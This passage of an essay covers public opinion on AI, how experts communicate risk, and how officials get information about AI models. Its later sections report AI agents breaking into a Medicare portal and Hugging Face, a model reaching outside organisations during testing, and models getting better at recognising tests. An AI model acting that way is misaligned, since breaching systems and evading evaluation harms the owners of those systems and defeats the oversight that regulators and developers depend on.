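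In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found the same pattern in other American survey data on climate change, evolution, the Big Bang and stem-cell research. They found little sign of it on nanotechnology or genetically modified food, so the pattern may appear only once a subject has become a marker of political or religious identity.

Kahan proposed that the pattern arises because people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their own side. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested the explanation on a large random sample of Americans and in 2023 reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The pattern is also a correlation, so it cannot show that teaching people science polarizes them. In experiments that Michael Ranney and Dav Clark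 published in 2016, a short explanation of the greenhouse effect made both liberals and conservatives more likely to accept that the climate is warming. Information can therefore change minds, and the deficit model's main mistake is assuming that people object because they are ignorant.

### What people know about AI

Better-educated Americans see more benefit in AI than others do, but they don't see less risk. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults about how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society.

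| Education | Very or extremely risky | Very or extremely beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 48.3% | 20.8% |
| Some college | 49.2% | 26.2% |
| Four-year degree or more | 48.1% | 27.8% |

Education is only a rough proxy for knowledge of AI, and graduates may expect more benefit simply because they have different jobs. But if schooling calmed people's fears, the share who saw high risk should have fallen with more education, and it varied by no more than about one percentage point.

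Many respondents also understood that chatbots can give wrong answers that sound convincing. About 74% agreed that an AI's definitive answer might still be wrong, and 53% had seen one give a wrong answer that sounded real. Only 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", the usual term for this, so an expert who tested the public's vocabulary would underestimate what people know.

GovAI's review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI*, found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can also be more concerned about certain risks or uses. Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?* calls AI an exception to the usual rule that people who feel informed about a technology feel positive about it. Its evidence is that many British adults feel fairly informed about AI, while 33% think its benefits outweigh the risks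 and 36% think the reverse. Those figures don't prove the claim, because the people who feel informed could all be among the 33%. A King's College London survey of 2,055 British adults gives the claim some support. According to Roar News' *The Imminent Burst*, the survey found that experience with AI did not make people comfortable with it, and that almost half of adults were limiting their use.

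People do lack some relevant facts. *What Do You Think About AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a survey of 3,513 British adults in which 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18% knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. People can't object to a use they have never heard of, so more information might well increase distrust. Black and Asian respondents were more worried than others about facial recognition in policing. Roshni Modhvadia, who worked on the survey at the Ada Lovelace Institute, points out that such tools affect minority communities disproportionately. Explaining how the software matches faces would not address that worry.

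The same article describes a case that fits the deficit model better. Researchers who ran focus groups on military AI found that inaccurate stories and conspiracy theories on social media had shaped most of the participants' assumptions. Correcting those assumptions would be worthwhile, even if some participants still opposed military AI.

### How AI researchers see the public

The AI researchers in the UCL survey tended to hold the deficit model, according to the team's first report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The report adds that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream". That means involving people once a system exists, as when a hospital consults patients about how to use a diagnostic tool it has already bought, rather than letting them help decide what to build.

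Researchers' answers to the survey's open question about their greatest worry fit this description. About 200 answers, or 5.4%, concerned non-experts misunderstanding AI. One respondent wished people understood AI the way they generally know "how a washing machine works". Another 1.6% of answers concerned whether experts themselves understand AI. Only about four people (0.1%) named the lack of public involvement in decisions. However, each person could name only one worry, so many others may also have wanted the public to have more say.

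Researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between sectors in how many thought that most people do not understand those risks, or that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Believing that the public is ignorant is only part of the deficit model, which also claims that ignorance causes the public's distrust. A person can hold that belief and still think the public should worry more.

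Some differences between researchers and the public are about values. The British public cares more than the researchers do about getting explanations for AI decisions. A patient could understand that a more accurate system is harder to explain and still prefer a less accurate one that gives reasons. Two-thirds of the researchers thought that AI's creators should be accountable for what their systems do in the world, which is hard to reconcile with consulting the public only after the creators have made the main decisions.

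Loakman and Lin recommend that the public learn more about AI and that practitioners spend more time with people outside the industry. Only the first recommendation follows the deficit model. Brigitte Nerlich, who wrote *Public engagement with AI*, thinks experts and the public have to listen to each other. After a webinar about bringing more outside voices into AI, she realised she could not follow much of what AI researchers said to one another because it depended on mathematics she had never learned.

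Social scientists can misjudge the public too. The University of Sheffield's evidence review *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* found that researchers who are positive about AI tend to find the public positive, while critics tend to find it worried. An official who reads only one group's surveys could get a distorted picture even if every figure was accurate.

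### Trust in companies and their leaders

People who speak for AI companies start at a disadvantage. Three in five Britons have an unfavourable view of the largest firms, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. In a five-country survey from June 2025, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

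Young Americans seem especially hostile to the industry's leaders. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that in August 2026 CNBC and a polling firm asked people aged 18 to 34 about nine technology executives. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, concludes from a survey of 1,000 young adults that nine top executives are "deeply loathed". TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* adds that nearly half of young people expect AI to harm their careers, which would give them reason to resent the executives selling it. However, someone could resent Sam Altman's wealth and still take his warnings seriously.

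*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, by Walter, Ophir and colleagues, compared Americans' views of different kinds of scientist between 2023 and 2025, on qualities such as credibility, prudence and freedom from bias. Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general. But opinion of AI scientists was less politicised than opinion of climate scientists, so a warning from an AI researcher may still reach people in both parties.

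Trust matters most when listeners can't check a claim for themselves. In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked students to rate 25 hazards. Students who trusted the authorities saw less risk and more benefit in hazards they knew little about, but trust made no clear difference for familiar ones. Few people can inspect an AI model, so most have to judge a statement about it partly by who is speaking.

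Listeners may doubt the speaker's competence, honesty or concern for people like them. Suppose a company announces that its new model has passed 500 safety tests. This might reassure someone who doubted the engineers' skill, but it will do little for someone who thinks the engineers are brilliant and the company will release whatever is profitable. An outside inspector with the power to stop a release might do more to address that suspicion.

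### Who speaks in the news

The public mostly hears about AI from the news, where executives feature heavily. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the University of Oxford studied 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about the industry's products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the articles' sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

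This study predates ChatGPT, and the balance may have changed since AI became a subject for political reporters. Members of the UCL team think a few voices still dominate. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) quotes them as writing that researchers' varied views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", including company leaders and self-proclaimed experts. Their survey shows that researchers' views vary, but the team did not measure news coverage, so it can't show whose views dominate there. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, also contrasts researchers' many worries with headlines full of warnings about extinction. Reporters could have found many of those warnings from sources other than executives.

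If executives dominate coverage of AI, the public often hears even accurate statements about it from people it distrusts. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that distrust of AI extends to the executives promoting it. Quoting more independent researchers might help, although readers who have seen many executives presented as "AI experts" may not distinguish between the two groups.

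### Which warnings people prefer

Campaigners for stricter AI rules disagree about whether to talk about extinction or about harms closer to daily life. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) recommends talking about everyday harms. Two of the four co-authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Of the other two, one works at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

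An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

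The method measures which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 11% of readers to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 10%. If most readers noticed the difference, nearly all of them would choose the jobs message, and the extinction message would look like a failure. The ranking would be the same if neither message persuaded anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not record whether anyone signed a petition or changed an opinion, so they could not estimate how persuasive any message was.

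People are also poor judges of what persuades them. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe collected 151 comparisons in which researchers had asked people which of two messages seemed more persuasive and had also measured the messages' actual effects. The message people rated higher was more effective only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The team's focus groups raise a doubt about its winning theme, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The results also depend on how well each message was written. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that removing it raises its theme's average to zero.

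Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weakness of extinction messages partly through terror management theory, which holds that people defend their existing beliefs when something reminds them of death. But when 21 laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project repeated a classic experiment on the theory's best-known effect, with about 2,200 participants, they found no overall effect. Simpler explanations, such as people finding extinction hard to imagine, do not depend on this theory.

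Randomised experiments give a more favourable picture of extinction messages. In the tests of the distraction argument described earlier, headlines about existential risk made readers think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Field's much smaller experiment with AI experts, written warnings made no significant difference. Neither experiment measured whether people took action, so extinction headlines could raise concern and still be worse than stories about jobs at getting people to write to a legislator.

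To find out how these messages affect behavior, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read about extinction, jobs or something unrelated, and then record what they do. If 10% of the control group signed a petition and a message raised that to 12%, each group would need about 3,800 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would then be more than three times the size of Trippenbach and colleagues' whole sample.

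### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI. Nate Soares, one of its authors, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

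On average, these people put the probability of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% afterwards, assuming companies kept developing AI largely unimpeded. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The effect depended on how much they said they already knew about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
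|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The figures for experts mean little because only two experts changed their answer. The study also had no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer he seems to want, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left unconvinced. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

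Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times more likely under the best-fitting hypothesis than under the hypothesis that rises and falls were equally likely. This is strong evidence that the answers moved upwards, but it does not show whether the arguments, the occasion or politeness moved them, or whether the new estimates are more accurate.

The audience was also unusual in that 93% already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. An hour's discussion may have taught them a good deal, or made a hard question seem easier than it is. Nobody tested whether they could explain the arguments on either side.

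### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that the public will stop trusting them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this happens in five experiments published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the climate. Some saw only a number, others also saw a range, and others read in words that the true figure might be higher or lower.

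Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. An expert who wants to be candid and keep an audience's trust should therefore give a numerical range, such as "between 3% and 8%", rather than describe the uncertainty verbally, as in "about 5%, though it could be somewhat higher or lower".

Most of these facts were measurements of the present, usually with narrow ranges, whereas readers of a forecast that AI has between a 1% and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe might reasonably conclude that nobody knows. Uncertainty about AI also comes largely from disagreement among experts. In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on communicating uncertainty and found that technical uncertainty, such as an error range, seldom harmed trust or belief, but disagreement among scientists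 often did. Van der Bles's reassuring results may therefore not apply to a report that presents experts' conflicting estimates of p(doom).

### The dispute over consensus messages

If disagreement weakens a message, telling people that experts agree should strengthen it. Climate campaigners have relied on this idea for years. In a 2015 study of 1,104 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some participants that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change. Those participants' estimates of the agreement rose by about 13 percentage points. The researchers call perceived consensus a "gateway belief" because correcting it should lead people to accept climate change, then worry about it and finally support action.

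Kahan replied in 2017 that, in his reanalysis of the data, the message had hardly changed participants' beliefs about climate change or their support for action compared with the control group. People who think scientists agree do tend to support climate policy, but they may think scientists agree because they already accept climate change. Van der Linden and two colleagues repeated the study with 6,301 people in 2019 and again reported a large change in perceived agreement and small changes in the other measures.

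In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published the broadest test, with 10,527 people in 27 countries. They reported effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The effect was 0.47 on perceived agreement, between 0.06 and 0.10 on beliefs about climate change, and 0.05 on worry. The message did not directly increase support for public action.

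If the scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.47 means that a randomly chosen person who read the message will score higher than a randomly chosen person who did not 63% of the time. With an effect of 0.06, the figure is 52%. Van der Linden can fairly say that consensus messages correct a mistake without polarising people, and Kahan that the correction changes little else. A campaigner might still find a tiny effect worthwhile if the message reached millions of people cheaply.

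It is hard to find a consensus on AI to report. Researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction range from almost nothing to near certainty, so "experts agree that AI threatens humanity" would mislead. The signatures on the 2023 extinction statement don't show a consensus, because they leave out everyone who declined to sign. A claim about misinformation would be safer, since 77% of the researchers in the UCL survey named it as a possible harm of AI, according to Tech Brew.

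### Persuading and informing

Several of these studies measure persuasion, because they define success as moving people towards the speaker's view. To measure whether a message informs people, researchers would have to test whether readers answer factual questions more accurately afterwards, including questions whose answers count against the speaker. In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Michael Blastland and four co-authors advised experts to inform people instead of persuading them, and to disclose uncertainty. The consensus message used by van der Linden, one of those co-authors, does some informing and some persuading. It corrects a factual error, but he also chose that fact for its expected effect on people's opinions.

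Trippenbach and colleagues recommend an openly persuasive strategy. They regard extinction as a serious danger, but suggest talking to the public about jobs and children to build demand for rules that would reduce AI's risks in general. Everything in such a campaign could be true, but supporters who joined to protect their jobs might be satisfied with retraining schemes, and might feel deceived on learning that the organisers were mainly worried about something else. Stating both concerns would avoid the problem, though it might attract fewer supporters.

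Informing people can also work against a speaker's aims. Before the Harvard event, the audience's average estimate of the risk was 50.5%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average answer to a similar but not identical question was 16.2%, and the median was 5%. The researchers' estimates may be too low, but an audience member who heard them might well have become less worried, so a speaker who only wanted to persuade would have had a reason to leave them out.

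## How officials get expert advice and company information

Officials need more from experts than the public does, because officials have to write rules, often by a fixed date. They also have powers the public lacks, such as ordering a company to hand over documents. Yet most of what they know about an advanced AI model comes from the company that built it, and other people select from or condense that information before officials read it.

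### From the laboratory to the rule

The company has the fullest record, including internal tests and logs of what its AI agents did. It publishes part of this in a report on each new model and, as Amodei has admitted, chooses what to leave out. Outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests on the models they can access. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access since 2 August 2026, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff.

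Panels of researchers combine many results into one document, and an adviser then reduces that to a page or two for a minister. Each step can remove an important condition. In the December cyber test, for example, OpenAI's models had their safeguards switched off when they broke into a simulated company network. A minister who reads only that AI can hack a company might write a rule for products on sale, even though those have safeguards.

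An accurate summary can also mislead. On 21 September 2026 the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Hugging Face's systems were real, but OpenAI was still evaluating the agents. Someone who read only the quotation could think the agents were already on sale, and European lawyers are now arguing over the distinction between agents under evaluation and products on sale.

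The panel published the brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which is quick for scientific advice. It issued an "advance unedited version" to have it ready for a meeting of world leaders. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI agents will stay controllable.

### Why officials leave research unused

The best-known summary of why officials don't use research is *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014), which draws mainly on health policy. It covers 145 studies from July 2000 to September 2012. *Reducing the global burden of Preterm Birth through knowledge transfer and exchange* reports that 63 of the studies listed good access to research and better dissemination as a help, and 49 listed close collaboration between researchers and policymakers.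 The main barriers were poor access to research and officials' lack of training in reading it. Oliver and her co-authors also stressed timing, because research that arrives after a vote is of little use.

These counts show how often studies mentioned a factor, not how much it matters. Officials who ignored a study for political reasons may prefer to tell an interviewer that they couldn't get hold of it. Oliver and colleagues also complained that few of the studies defined "policy", "evidence" or "policymaker", so the studies may not all have measured the same thing.

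Officials need information they can use, as well as access to it. *Barriers and facilitators to uptake of systematic reviews by policy makers* lists dense layout, information overload and a failure to connect the evidence to policy choices as barriers. Although AI companies' long reports on their models are easy to download, they are hard to use. The US government's framework for testing models is only seven pages long, but it is secret.

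There is little research on officials and AI. In a 2025 paper, Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and two colleagues reported that many local American officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Leticia García Martínez of the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 and found that very few were up to date. She was lobbying them at the time, so she may have noticed what they didn't know about her own subject more than what they knew about other AI issues.

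Both stories and expert information seem to get legislators' attention. In an experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonprofit to email 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy. A message that told a story drew about as much engagement as one that gave expert information, and both did better than a plain message. The researchers measured actions such as clicking a link, so the experiment can't show whether either message improved a law.

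### Four roles for an expert

Experts who do reach an official can help in quite different ways. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes four roles. The examples concern an official deciding whether to require tests of AI models for hacking skills.

| Role | What the expert does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes findings without considering any decision | A researcher works out how a model represents computer code |
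| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions that officials ask | An evaluator reports how often a model breaks into a test network |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one policy or a narrow set | An executive or campaigner calls for mandatory tests |
| Honest broker | Sets out the available policies and their likely consequences | A committee compares voluntary tests, mandatory tests, licences and no new rule |

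Pielke thinks the appropriate role depends on the dispute. If a tornado is approaching, everybody in the building wants to survive, so a reliable report of its path practically settles what to do. No scientific finding could settle a dispute over abortion that way. Pielke thinks pure scientists and arbiters can help when people share values and the facts are fairly certain. Otherwise, an expert who wants to affect policy has to choose between advocacy and brokering. The hacking tests involve both kinds of question. Whether a model can break into a network is largely factual, but how long to delay a useful product for the sake of safety depends largely on values.

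Pielke objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a preferred policy as if the science required it, but not to open advocacy. An arbiter might report that tests show a model can break into hospital computer systems. A stealth advocate might say the same tests show that governments must ban the model, but that conclusion also depends on an unstated judgement about how much risk is acceptable and what else a government could do.

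A common objection to Pielke is that no broker is neutral, because somebody has to decide which policies to compare. The committee in the table, for example, left out a permanent ban and a public takeover of the companies. Officials can also shape advice before the experts start work. The European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, whose *The next phase of artificial intelligence* came out in November 2026, begins with a scoping stage. During this stage, a secretariat that links the ethics advisers to the Commission works out with colleagues exactly what advice is needed.

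Some brokers are much fairer than others, even if the objection is right that none is perfectly neutral. Pielke expected committees with varied members to do the job better than individuals. A practical way to check a committee's fairness is to ask supporters of each policy whether the committee has described it as they would. This check misses supporters of policies the committee never listed, so the committee should also publish who chose the list.

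### The International AI Safety Report as a boundary organisation

A boundary organisation works between researchers and officials. The political scientist David Guston, who developed the idea around 2000, said that such an organisation must produce things both sides can use, involve people from both sides as well as professional go-betweens, and be accountable to both.

The governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs the report, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and the second, with contributions from more than 100 experts, came out on 3 February 2026. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts, but the writers decide the final text.

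This differs from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That process is slow and gives reluctant governments a chance to soften the wording, but they can hardly claim afterwards that they never accepted it. The AI report's writers have more freedom, but governments have less reason to feel bound by the result. *Time* reported that the United States, which backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

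The report meets Guston's first two criteria fairly well and the third only loosely. Its writers answer to other researchers through their reputations, and a dissatisfied government can do little except withdraw its support. Bengio, who chairs the report, signed the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which makes him an issue advocate in Pielke's sense outside that role. His advocacy gives officials who oppose a pause an excuse to ignore the report, though it doesn't make the report biased.

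The report mainly describes disagreements and makes no policy recommendations. On whether humans could lose control of AI, the first edition said that some experts think it implausible, others think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This summary is honest, but it omits how many experts hold each view and which evidence would change their minds. An official could read it as describing an even split or a large majority with a few dissenters.

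The 2026 edition found that AI systems were improving quickly but unevenly, solving very hard mathematics problems while failing at some simpler tasks. It warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes pre-release tests less reliable. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks that year, though most such measures were voluntary.

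Those findings describe the models of 2025. The UK institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows more than fourfold in ten months (2^(10/4.7) ≈ 4.4), so an official who read the report in December would have badly underestimated current models. The report's team tried to address this in late 2025 by publishing two shorter updates between editions.

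People who advise governments do use the report. The Singapore Consensus on safety research built on it, and California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy borrowed its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. But a citation doesn't show that the report changed anyone's decision. To show that, researchers would have to find a clause that officials added, dropped or rewrote after reading it, and so far such evidence is lacking.

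### The Medicare portal

A panel can summarise only what companies have disclosed. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards. The company later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

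Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
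| The agency had the email, but the prime minister's office had not heard | 10 September to about 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, and may have found it somewhat earlier. It then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The country's AI Safety Institute and National Cyber Security Coordinator were among those who learned of the breach only after nine days.

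OpenAI withheld news of the Medicare breach from the Australian government for at least four weeks. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure, and that three other government systems may have been affected.

No Australian law specifically required an AI company to report such an incident. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported on a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that covered this gap. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had tried to write its own standards for when to notify a government and would support a law so that companies did not have to decide alone. Australia's privacy law does require organisations to report serious leaks of personal data they hold, but in this case Services Australia held the data.

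Since January, SB 53, a law in OpenAI's home state of California, has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. But the law's category for loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or injury, so the Medicare breach probably fell outside it. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach to California, the report would not necessarily have reached officials in Canberra.

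If Australia had required companies to report a breach within three days of discovering it, the total delay would have fallen from about 92 days to at most 66. The deadline would have shortened only the second of the three stages, between discovery and reporting. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents as they worked, and the last depended on how the government handled its own inbox.

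Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) explains that the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review in November, including one to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) makes the outcome sound more settled than it is. The government did not publish the review or its findings, so outside experts can't check whether the recommendations fit what went wrong.

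### The unpublished testing framework

By 1 August 2026, US officials had finished their voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. This is the plaintiff's view, and outsiders cannot verify it while the text remains secret. The nonprofit gave Marcus a first batch of 132 pages, which revealed very little (*Secret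 US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus, 2026).

The two sides then agreed on a narrower list of documents. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of these records. The index lists the seven-page framework, a draft executive order relevant to the legal authority for it, and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

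The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies, and to release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The government cited exemptions for national security, information protected by a cybersecurity law, confidential business information and internal legal advice. It also said it could not separate out any passage for release. In the documents Bot Mutiny reviewed, no court had yet ruled on these grounds.

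Some secrecy is sensible. A developer who knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them, and a company's customer list may be commercially sensitive. These reasons don't obviously apply to the definition of a covered model or to what companies agree to do, and officials could publish both while keeping the test questions secret.

The secrecy also prevents state legislators who want to require testing from knowing whether a bill would duplicate, contradict or fill a gap in the federal framework. Congressional committees, which Democrats will chair from January, can subpoena documents, but the White House has refused a court-supervised request and may resist a subpoena too.

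### Brussels and the escaped agents

The European Commission had more legal power than Australia but still had trouble getting information about security incidents at two AI companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. Officials judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

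The AI Office lacked basic information. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, officials asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. Independent experts on the Commission's scientific panel contributed questions. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Nothing published shows that either company refused to answer, but what they sent voluntarily was not enough for the AI Office. The public has not seen their replies.

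Of the three cases, Europe had the strongest reporting duty on paper. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, although the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. A voluntary code that both companies signed sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. A Commission official replied that the law becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

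If Scannell's reading is right, the AI Office would have no say over models that companies use only internally, which may be the most capable ones and may lack the usual safeguards. If the official is right, an escape counts only if it affects Europe, so the AI Office might never hear of a breach like the one in Australia, even though the same company's next escape could happen anywhere.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

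Officials could fine a company for hiding an incident only if they learned that it had happened. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out that the law's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The scientific panel has also worried that many incidents go unreported. Even a company that answers honestly can list only the escapes it has noticed, and OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to notice the one in Australia.

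## Structured disagreement between opposed experts

Even if AI companies reported every incident immediately, experts would still disagree about how dangerous AI will become. A few projects have brought opposed experts together to find out why. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree show that they can state each other's views fairly, then agree on what evidence would change their minds. Participants often search for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger dispute.

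### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters to predict threats to humanity and persuade one another. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved much in four months of discussion, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

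This is odd in theory, because the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs can't keep disagreeing once their current estimates are common knowledge. Karger's team suspects that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when a forecast is about the distant future and nobody will be embarrassed by the result. As evidence, the team notes that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. The most worried participants also overestimated how worried the others were. A simpler explanation is that the two sides started from different beliefs, in which case Aumann's theorem doesn't apply.

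Some readers blamed the results on the format, since participants had dozens of other questions to answer and perhaps none of the participants had made the case for AI risk well.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

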